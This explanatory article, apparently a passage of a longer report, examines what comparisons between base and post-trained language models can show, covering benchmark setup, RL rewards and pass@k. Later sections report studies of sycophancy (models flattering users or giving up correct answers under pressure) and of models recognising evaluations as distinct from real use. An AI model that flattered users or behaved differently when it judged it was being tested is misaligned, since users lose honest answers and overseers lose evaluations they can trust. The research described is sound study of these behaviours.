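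Post-training also changed how the models used background information. Laubrock told them in one prompt that 20 percent of the texts were by an AI, and in another that 80 percent were. An ideal judge would shift its log-odds, a logarithmic measure of how strongly it favours one answer, by 2.77 between the two prompts. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, and five of the six finished models by 3.67 to 10.93. The finished models generally gave more extreme preferences, consistent with the overconfidence other researchers measured.

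A second task had the opposite result. Laubrock asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, using 748 pairs of true and false statements. Probes found the right answer essentially every time in all six base models, but several of these models answered as if the "not" were absent. Post-training largely fixed this. The table gives d′ for the models' answers on both tasks.

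| Model | Textbook summaries, base → finished | Negated statements, base → finished |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.01 → −0.49 | 0.06 → 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.64 → 0.68 | 1.97 → 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.55 → −0.02 | 4.54 → 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 → −0.44 | 0.80 → 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 → −0.04 | −0.88 → 4.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.01 → 0.39 | 4.54 → 3.80 |

Three finished models reached 4.54 on the negated statements, the highest score the test allows. Their bases had scored −0.88, 1.97 and 4.54. As in the worked example, these real models reached equal results from very different starting points. A few of the figures are less reliable because the models put little probability on the two permitted answers. The Gemma bases put less than a third on them for the negated statements, and the finished Olmo 3 put only about 30 percent on them for the summaries.

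To find where in the network the changes sat, Laubrock built hybrids from the lower layers of one checkpoint and the upper layers of another. The upper layers did not decide the outcome, which suggests that post-training affects more than the last steps before an answer. When the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers came from the base and the rest from the SFT model, the hybrid scored 0.59 on the summaries, at least as well as the base. When the first 8 came from the SFT model and the other 24 from the base, the hybrid scored −0.50. That is worse than the SFT model itself, so combining layers can affect the score in its own right, and hybrids are imprecise evidence about where a change arises.

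He then copied internal activations from one checkpoint into another at selected parts of the prompt. Halfway up the network, copying the activations at the text changed nothing on the authorship task, but copying those at the question after the text transferred the whole difference between the base and the SFT model. Post-training seemed to have left the model's processing of the text unchanged and altered only how the model used the result when it reached the question.

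In lower layers, this was only partly true. In Apertus, the activations at the text accounted for some of the difference. For negated statements, the activations at the statement accounted for up to 82 percent of the repair in OLMo 2 and between 19 and 45 percent in three other models. Post-training had changed how OLMo 2 encoded negated sentences as well as how it answered questions about them. An outsider trying to recover the base model by removing only the assistant behaviour would therefore miss part of what had changed.

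Laubrock also tested whether training data could set the direction of such a change. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. The added judgments raised d′ from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper passages and from −0.12 to 1.39 on the summaries. On the chats, d′ fell from 0.04 to −0.58, because the features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chat messages. Random labels had little effect on the newspaper passages and summaries. A small part of the training data can thus improve one judgment and worsen a closely related one, which makes the effect of unpublished data very hard to guess.

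The experiment doesn't explain the decline in the official models, since the ordinary conversations alone failed to reproduce it. The study is also limited because the German texts are not public, the newspaper passages come from only 14 articles, and larger models may behave differently. Many models gave the same yes-or-no answer to nearly every text, so the scores reflect small differences in preference more than decisions. The negated statements are public, so anyone can repeat that part of the study.

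### Why restored text continuation is not the original base

Outsiders have tried to restore base-like behaviour to gpt-oss. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* describes a version of the smaller model that produces natural-looking text again. It may be useful to people who want varied prose, but its ability to continue text doesn't show that it matches the original base model. GPT-2, Kimi K2 Base and Olmo 3 Base can all continue text, even though they have very different weights and assign very different probabilities to what comes next.

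The finished weights are the base weights plus all the changes made in post-training. OpenAI published only the finished weights, so outsiders cannot subtract the changes to recover the base weights. Training the finished model on ordinary text changes the weights again, in ways that depend on the new text, and does not steer them back to their earlier values. The model can learn to stop answering like an assistant while keeping other effects of post-training, such as a narrower range of ideas or a change in how it interprets the word "not".

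Repeating the original training would also be very expensive. The *gpt-oss model card* gives trillions of tokens of text and 2.1 million processor-hours for the larger model, with nearly ten times fewer hours for the smaller. A short retraining can shift the model's general style, but it covers only a tiny part of what the base learned. If post-training made a rare phrase or fact less likely, retraining on text that never mentions it is unlikely to restore the old probability.

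The file format removes still more information. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* quotes OpenAI as saying that the weights of the model's experts, over 90 percent of the total, are stored in a four-bit format. Rounding to four bits turns many slightly different numbers into the same one, so even someone who knew exactly what post-training had added could not recover the exact original weights by subtracting it.

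Outsiders also cannot measure how closely a restored gpt-oss matches the original base model, because only OpenAI has that checkpoint. They could try the same restoration on Olmo 3 and compare the result with its published base.

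## What a comparison of base models measures

Comparing base models can show whose pretraining worked better, provided that the tester treats them all alike and accounts for test-like material in their training data. Finished models' scores also depend on post-training and the test setup, so comparing them can't show this. Comparing a finished model with its own base should show what post-training added, but researchers have disagreed since 2025 about how to interpret that result.

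### How testers question each kind of model

A base model continues text, so a tester needs a prompt that an answer would naturally follow. Testers usually use a few-shot prompt, which puts solved examples before the real question. Hugging Face's first leaderboard of open models used five examples for GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and 25 for ARC, a set of school science questions.

A base model doesn't have to write anything to be tested on multiple-choice questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares two ways of asking them. In the usual format for the knowledge test MMLU, the prompt lists four lettered options and the model has to pick one. In a cloze test, the prompt leaves out the options, and the tester calculates the probability the model gives each full answer as a continuation. For example, a model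 passes the cloze version of "The capital of Australia is" by giving "Canberra" a higher probability than "Sydney". In the lettered version, it must also connect Canberra with the right letter, which is a separate skill.

Finished models receive the question in their chat format and usually reason at length before they answer. Their score depends on how many tokens they may use and whether they have tools such as web search. For agents, it also depends on the software that runs their commands and returns the results. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, Muse Spark scored 50.2 percent without tools and 58 percent in a mode where several agents work in parallel. Token use also varies between models on the same test. Muse Spark wrote 58 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis's Intelligence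 Index, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 157 million.

Scores also vary with the grading program, which has to find the final answer in the model's text and decide whether it is right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such programs. In one audit, four common configurations accepted between 54 and 95 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the official one but written differently. Changing only how the answer is extracted can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

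A format that suits finished models can lower a base model's score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models did much worse on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of that test, when questions were put in the official chat format. Published scores for the same base model can therefore differ widely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured 41.6 percent for the Qwen2.5-7B base on MATH-500, while a study in Gupta and Joshi's survey started from 4.8 percent. Training in that study raised the score to 75.9 percent, a gain of 71 points over its own starting score but only 34 over the score in *Spurious Rewards*.

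Chandak, Goel and Prabhu collected papers on reinforcement learning (RL) whose reported base model scores differed from official or standardised results. They accept that comparing a base model given examples with a trained model given none is not entirely fair. But adding examples to a prompt takes little effort, so they argue that training that is meant to improve reasoning should at least raise scores more than adding examples does.

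### Equal final scores from unequal bases

Suppose two finished models both score 70 percent on a test, but one was built from a base model that scored 40 percent and the other from a base model that scored 55. Post-training added 30 points to the first and 15 to the second, so the first developer was better at post-training and the second was better at pretraining. A reader who saw only the final scores could not tell this. If the first developer gained five more points from post-training, its model would lead by 75 to 70 despite having the weaker base.

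Someone who knows only the final score can't work out the base model's score or the gain from post-training. The same problem arises with probabilities in the previous section's formula for ideal RL. Raschka's estimate that the best open model trails by about three months also compares finished models, so the lag could have arisen in pretraining, post-training or both.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick shows how much post-training alone can change a model's ranking. LMArena ranks chat models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. In April 2025, an experimental version of Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation took second place. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later. Meta made both by post-training the same base model, so differences in pretraining can't explain the 30-place gap.

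An outsider also cannot estimate the base's score by subtracting a typical gain, because the same post-training works better on some bases than on others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the reward on some training questions, so that wrong answers earned it. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72 percent on MATH-500 with 40 percent of questions reversed, but Llama 3.1 8B's performance collapsed when 30 percent were reversed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that tolerance of wrong labels also varies by subject. Qwen models tolerated up to 70 percent wrong labels in mathematics and science, but on problems about graphs their performance fell when 50 percent of labels were wrong.

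A better base score doesn't guarantee a better finished model. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) applied the same post-training to successive pretraining checkpoints of three open models and found that, past a certain point, more pretraining made them harder to fine-tune. The checkpoint with the highest base score may therefore not be the best one to post-train.

### Training on the test task

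Testing base models directly avoids the effects of post-training, but not the effects of preparing for the tests during pretraining. Developers know which tests will be used, and many include similar material in their pretraining data, such as exam questions with answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task". It differs from training on the actual test questions, and they consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable. But it can make one base model score higher than another that learned just as much from the rest of its data.

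They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, technical reports began to mention practices such as adding instructions to pretraining data. To compare models trained with different amounts of computing power, they fitted this equation:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r.

C is pretraining compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The constant r is the score from guessing, c is the point where models start to beat guessing, and α is how fast accuracy then rises. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

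Next they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, which would be expected if the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

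Two further experiments support this explanation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only the older models, the practised models led the unpractised ones by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much like the original gap between new and old. Fine-tuning both groups removed the gap again. The second experiment changed the question format. Newer models had no significant advantage on ARC and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, when both used the cloze method, but they led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions with lettered options. On MMLU, switching from letters to cloze cut their lead from about 7 points to less than one. Memorising leaked MMLU questions would not by itself explain why the newer models gained an advantage on ARC and HellaSwag when the options had letters.

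The practice material also changed the ranking of developers. As released, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia research models did no better than guessing. After the same fine-tuning, all three families performed about equally well for their training compute.

This correction equalises practice on only one kind of task, so two base models that then score the same on MMLU may still differ at writing or programming. All 56 models are far smaller than the trillion-parameter systems of 2026. Such practice has probably become more common, since Ai2 now includes instructions and worked reasoning in mid-training. The results also held for 36 instruction and chat models, so the method can reduce the effect of unequal practice among finished models, but it can't separate a finished model's pretraining from its post-training.

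### Skills that standard tests miss

Two base models can also score alike because the tests don't measure something important. For Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, a series of controlled experiments, Allen-Zhu (2025) compared network designs by training 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one or two trillion tokens. Allen-Zhu tested them before any post-training, because a difference found later could have come from the post-training data.

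One comparison was between transformers, the standard design, and linear models, which compress everything read so far into a memory of fixed size. At 8 billion parameters, one of the linear models averaged 67.9 percent on 13 standard tests and a transformer 67.1 percent. Allen-Zhu then gave both models five people's birth years, scattered through about 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. The transformer was right 98 percent of the time and the linear model 68 percent. The standard tests mostly depend on knowledge stored in the weights, so they hardly measure how well a model finds information in its input.

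None of the base models could reliably solve a slightly harder puzzle. The prompt listed three people's birth years and, for each of three other people, which of the first three was born in the same year. The model had to give the birth year of one person in the second group. Most models were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing among the three years, and only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 percent. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so a finished model built on the same base might solve the puzzle easily by reasoning first.

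Controlled comparisons of this kind are expensive, with each 8-billion-parameter run costing roughly $100,000. All the models were trained on the same corpus, whereas commercial developers' base models differ in design, data and compute at once, so a difference between their scores doesn't show which of these caused it.

### When random rewards raise a score

Some base models improve a lot from post-training that teaches them nothing. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO, a common RL method. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Across runs, they changed only what earned a reward.

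| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

The base model started at 49.4 percent, and training with rewards assigned by coin flip raised its score to about 71. Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model works through a problem in Python code that it can't run. The base model already did this in 65 percent of its answers. Those answers were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the rest. After training, even with useless rewards, the model wrote code in at least 90 percent of its answers. That shift alone would raise the score only to about 58 if both kinds of answer stayed as accurate as before,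 so at least one kind must have become more accurate.

A reward set by coin flip favours no answer over another, so it should cancel out on average. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a token at 50 percent can rise to 60, while one at 1 percent can rise only to 1.2. Clipping therefore lets habits that are already common increase more than rare ones.

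The same useless rewards mostly failed on Llama and OLMo models. They also did little for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2025 AIME problems, which were written after its training data ended, changing its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Correct rewards did clearly better on those problems.

Wu and colleagues attribute the MATH-500 gains to leaked test questions. They gave models the first 60 percent of each problem's text and checked whether the models could write the rest word for word.

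| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B even gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, evidently because it had seen many of them in training. Wu and colleagues then repeated the RL experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have leaked into the training data. Rewarding correct answers improved the model steadily, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

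*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes both explanations. They found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba family, so leaked questions can't be the only cause. They also calculated that clipping provides almost no learning signal of its own. Clipping makes the model's answers more uniform, which only sometimes helps. They cite another group that found no consistent benefit from random rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), however, supports the leak explanation, reporting the same signs of memorised tests in the newer Qwen3-8B and none in Llama or OLMo.

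Leaked questions probably account for much of the result on MATH-500, though how random rewards work remains unsettled. Whatever the explanation, a large gain after RL is hard to interpret when comparing base models, because it may come from a well-designed method or from memorized material and existing behaviors that almost any training would have brought out.

### Counting one answer or a hundred

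Most benchmarks count a model's first answer to each problem. To find out what a model can do at all, researchers let it try repeatedly and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem is right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this over its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

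Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem in a benchmark on any given attempt. After post-training, the model has a 60 percent chance per attempt on 70 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. The base model's pass@k is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, and the post-trained model's is 0.7 × (1 − 0.4ᵏ).

| Answers per problem (k) | Base | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 42% |
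| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 23 | 69% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

The post-trained model does far better when each model gives one answer, but the base model overtakes it at 24 answers. The base model is therefore the better choice only for someone who can generate many answers and recognise a correct one, for example by running tests on a computer program.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, it compared base models (Qwen2.5 at 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions that other groups had trained by RL directly from those bases. Both models in each pair got the same prompt without examples and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The RL models did better when k was small, but at tens or hundreds of answers the bases caught up and then passed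 them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base led by about 9 points at k = 128. Tests of programming and visual geometry gave similar results, though the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions the base models could already find, but no longer able to find some others. They noted that the base models gave high probability to the RL models' solutions. During one of their own training runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised pass@k above the base model's at every k they tested. The claimed limit therefore applies to RL, not to post-training in general.

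A base model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. For this reason, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against treating high pass@k as proof of reasoning. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved. The base had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. Programs that must pass many tests are also hard to get right by luck. Guessing can't explain the whole result, though it could inflate the base's lead on the hardest mathematics tests.

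### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

The best-known reply is that the RL runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer than usual and reported solution strategies that the base model never produced, even with extensive sampling. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that progress slowed after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes got worse.

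Another reply, from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, is that ordinary RL has almost no way to improve pass@256. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. If one is right, the model's success rate is around one in eight, and its pass@256 is already almost 100 percent. Further training on the problem can make success more frequent, but it also narrows the range of solutions, which can make the model lose its rare successes on other problems.

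Their experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows this. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, accuracy on two hard tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. The model learned to solve some problems that the base had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256 on hard tests rose above the base's. Pass@256 can therefore fall even as a model learns to solve new problems, and part of what Yue and colleagues observed may reflect current RL practice more than a limit of RL itself.

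*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also reports that models solved a wider range of problems after RL, which was applied to checkpoints taken during pretraining. Both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' result, because in many of their comparisons the base model overtook the RL-trained model only at k above 32. *RL Excursions* also found that a checkpoint's pass@k before RL predicted its performance afterwards, which makes pass@k useful for choosing a base model.

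Most other studies from 2026 find that RL mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen base model got wrong with its most probable answer but solved after RL. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. These problems are fairly easy, though, and the same paper found that longer training could modestly improve reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a study in which a single opening word, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, recovered much of the gain from RL without training.

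Token limits can also make a starting model look incapable. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published RL models with the models they started from, using eight answers per problem, and split each change in accuracy into three parts:

change in pass@1 = finishing + reliability + reach.

Finishing is the effect of reaching an answer before the token limit. Reliability is the effect of being right more often once finished. Reach is calculated from the problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the corresponding problems that the RL model lost.

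At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82 percent of the change. The starting models often could have solved a problem but ran out of tokens. On problems where RL had helped models finish within 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44 percent at that limit and the RL models scored 68 percent. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80 percent. Where the starting models already had enough tokens, the gain was mostly in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang checked 144 cases in which only the RL model had solved a physics problem, and confirmed about five of them.

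One of the 20 models was a later version of ProRL. At its training limit of 8,000 tokens, its whole gain on physics came from finishing more of its answers. That weakens the case for prolonged RL, but physics was not ProRL's main subject, and eight attempts can't establish what a model is unable to do. All 20 models started from systems that had learned to reason from a stronger model's examples. Yang calls these systems "bases", but researchers would class them as post-trained, so the study measures only the RL stage.

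*Steepest Paths First* (2026) shows how much the comparison depends on testing both models under equal conditions. The model before RL solved far fewer problems at large k when its prompt suppressed reasoning. When both models used the reasoning format and a limit of 16,000 tokens, its results came close to the RL model's. RL still improved single-answer accuracy by 7.2 points and made answers a quarter shorter, but it barely widened the range of solvable problems.

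Allen-Zhu takes a similar view in work on pretraining. In earlier experiments in the same series, skills missing at the end of pretraining were very hard to add later without training for almost as long again. Allen-Zhu accepts that prolonged RL can extend what a model can do, but recommends adding reasoning examples early in pretraining instead of relying on RL.

Current evidence suggests that RL improves models mostly by raising the probability of solutions the starting model could already reach, and that it adds a smaller number of new ones. This evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics. The developers of the largest models run RL at a much greater scale, with 30 million attempts for Inkling, which may add more new solutions. Outsiders can't measure pass@k before and after RL for Inkling or Kimi K3, because neither has a public base model.

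### Base models in technical reports

Developers' own reports have become less useful for comparing base models as rivals have withheld their bases. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 compared its base with that of V2 and with two leading open bases of the time, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 405B. Seven months later, Moonshot compared the Kimi K2 base with those of DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-72B. It used the older Qwen model because Alibaba had withheld the base of Qwen3-235B. In 2026, Arcee compared its base with the ageing GLM-4.5 base, and DeepSeek compared the V4 base with that of its own V3.2.

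An old base model is easier to beat than a current one. It was probably trained with less compute and weaker data, and it may also have been trained less on the test format. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study, that last difference alone accounted for 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Kimi K2's lead over Qwen2.5-72B is therefore poor evidence about how K2 would compare with the base of Qwen3-235B. Comparing a new base with the same company's previous one is more informative if the developer tests both in the same way, but it measures only that company's progress.

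When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it said that its new pretraining method matched Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute. According to The Decoder, this would make Muse Spark much more efficient than the leading base models then available. Because the claim is about pretraining, checking it requires both base models, a common test and figures for the compute used to train each. Outsiders had Maverick's base model but not Muse Spark's. Meta has since published Muse Spark Open, but this is a finished version, so outsiders still can't test the base model.

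The finished models' scores can't settle the claim either. Muse Spark scored 52 on the Intelligence Index at launch, while Maverick had scored 18 a year earlier. That difference includes the effects of Muse Spark's RL and its long reasoning before each answer, so even an inefficiently pretrained model might have improved a great deal. Meta also said that its RL made the model more reliable without narrowing the variety of its reasoning. Comparing pass@k curves for the base and finished models would be a good test of this, but it also requires the base. Meta could let an independent tester check both claims by running the base on Meta's servers, without publishing the weights.

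### What each comparison can support

The right comparison depends on the claim. A company choosing a coding assistant needs to know only how the finished models perform with its own tools and budget. Claims about pretraining or the effect of RL require more than a comparison of finished models.

| Comparison | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two finished models | Which works better in that setup | Mixes pretraining, post-training and test conditions |
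| Two bases with the same prompts | Which does better on that test as released | One may have practised the format more |
| Two bases after the same fine-tuning | Which is the better starting point for that kind of task | Says little about other tasks |
| A base and its finished model, one answer each | How much more dependable post-training made the model | A poor prompt or short token limit exaggerates the gain |
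| A base and its finished model, many answers each | Whether post-training widened or narrowed the range of solved problems | Lucky guesses, and too few attempts to prove inability |
| A developer's scores for an unpublished base | What the developer measured by its own method | Nobody else can repeat the test |

Comparing base models after identical fine-tuning is the most convincing way to rank their pretraining, especially when the comparison covers several kinds of task and the compute used for each base is known. Among the largest models of 2026, outsiders can currently include DeepSeek V4 Pro in such a comparison, but not Kimi K3, Inkling or Muse Spark.

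## What researchers can and cannot study without base weights

Most research that needs a base model can still be done, because Ai2 and a few other organisations publish small models with checkpoints from every stage of training. But without the base weights of Kimi K3 or Inkling, nobody outside Moonshot or Thinking Machines Lab can check whether the findings hold for those systems. Some studies require more than a single base model, such as checkpoints from partway through training or several base models trained on the same data.

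### Tracing a trait to its stage of training

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers have usually blamed preference tuning, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with three benchmarks on three models whose developers published a checkpoint after each training stage: Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The table averages the scores over the three models.

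| Kind of sycophancy | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with an opinion the user has stated | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference tuning changed little on average. Most of the increase in flattery happened during SFT, while the base models gave up correct answers most often. The base scores are the least certain, because base models sometimes wrote incoherent answers that had to be left out. A researcher with only the finished weights would have just the last column and could easily keep blaming preference tuning.

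Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 741 checkpoints of 30 models. They wrote the model's first answer to a moral question themselves, then had the user disagree or make a neutral remark. They measured how much more often the model reversed its answer after disagreement than after a neutral remark. For Olmo 3 7B, this difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of the start of mid-training, when Ai2 added data containing instructions. For the 8-billion-parameter Apertus v1, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, which raised it from 10 to 27 points.

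The Olmo 3 base model is a checkpoint taken after mid-training, so it already had the tendency. Someone who compared only the base and the finished model might wrongly conclude that the tendency came from ordinary web text. Finding the stage where it emerged required checkpoints from before the base.

A base also does little to predict on which questions a finished model will give in to pressure. Huang and Cai tried to predict this for Tülu 3 8B, beyond what they could predict from the model's answers without pressure. Its own checkpoint after preference tuning removed 85 percent of the remaining error. The best alternative, a different finished model built on the same base, removed 19 percent. Across the models they compared in this way, the base removed at most 15 percent. An auditor looking for a model's weak spots would therefore learn more from a late post-training checkpoint than from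 the base.

For other traits, researchers compare directions in a model's internal activations. They find the direction that best separates, say, requests the model refuses from requests it answers, and do the same in another checkpoint. The cosine between the two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found only a weak precursor of refusal in a base model, so post-training had built most of the refusal mechanism. Across 13 checkpoints from late in pretraining, the precursor's cosine with the finished model's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

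Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied whether Olmo 3 models can distinguish a test from ordinary use. They derived a direction in the models' activations from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The direction already separated tests from real conversations in the base models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the separation clearer and changed the direction. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after SFT was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Training after SFT hardly changed the direction.

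The two studies used different methods, so their cosines aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast is large. It also matters to developers who want to change these traits, because they can alter refusal through post-training but may have to look at the pretraining data to deal with evaluation awareness. Researchers can find both directions in the finished weights, but can't tell from those weights alone where either one originated.

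### Reinforcement learning from a base

To test whether a model can learn to reason from rewards alone, researchers need one that hasn't already been trained on worked reasoning. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran this test at an unusual scale. The team, from Renmin University and the Chinese company Ant Group, applied reinforcement learning directly to Ling-2.5-1T-Base, which has a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active. They had the model generate 16 answers to each problem, rewarded correct results and the required format, and raised the length limit from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during training.

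After this first stage, the model solved 84.2 percent of the 2026 AIME problems. Its answers had become very long, so the team selected short correct ones, cut the redundant parts and fine-tuned the original base on them. A second stage of RL then raised the score to 92.5 percent. The method therefore uses the base twice, first as the starting point for RL and then for fine-tuning on the shortened answers.

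Tang and colleagues conclude that RL first widened the range of problems the model could solve and then, over a longer period, made it more reliable within that range. Their finding bears on the dispute over whether RL adds ability, since most of the evidence so far comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters. Researchers could not run the same experiment on the published version of Kimi K3 because it already reasons before every answer. They could only measure what further RL adds.

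The choice of base checkpoint matters too. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes work linking poor RL results to overtrained checkpoints whose outputs had become less varied. The researchers who did that work suggest measuring this variety before starting RL, which helps only if the developer has published several checkpoints.

### Adapting a model to a new language

*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) used Basque to test the usual order for adapting a model, which is to continue pretraining a base model and then train it to follow instructions. The study varied the Basque text, the instruction data and the starting model, and evaluated the results with benchmarks and human judges. Plain Basque text was essential, but starting from a model that already followed instructions in English worked better than starting from the base model.

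Other groups have also managed without a base model. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) describes continued pretraining of the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B on a Macedonian corpus, followed by supervised fine-tuning. The continued pretraining needed only four processors. A missing base model is therefore less of an obstacle to this kind of work than it might seem.

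One cheap method does need the base. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) adapted models to programming languages that barely appear in their training data, such as Gleam. The researchers continued pretraining the base on code in the new language, then added the developer's own post-training to it by arithmetic on the weights:

new model = adapted base + (finished model − original base).

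Subtracting the original base model's weights from those of its post-trained version gives the change that post-training made to each weight. Adding that difference to an adapted base takes almost no computation, and it improved the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 12 percent on average over the adapted base alone. Without the original base, nobody can calculate the difference, so a team would have to carry out its own instruction training.

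### Changing the pretraining data

Researchers usually have to train their own models to learn how pretraining data shapes a model's behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch that differed only in the texts about AI in their data. Text about AI systems made the models behave worse when a prompt told them they were AI assistants, and extra text about well-behaved AI made them behave better. The differences persisted after SFT and DPO.

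*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes adding passages of reflection about safety to the pretraining text. The researchers tested their base models before any fine-tuning. Attacks succeeded 9.89 percent of the time against the ordinary base model, 2.92 percent against the one trained with reflections, and 1.01 percent against a variant with added hints. If they had tested only finished models, safety training might have hidden the difference or produced part of it.

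A developer's published base model would not be enough for this research, because it reflects only one choice of training data. Outsiders could still use it to test whether a behaviour was present before post-training, which is a more limited question.

### Substitutes for a missing base

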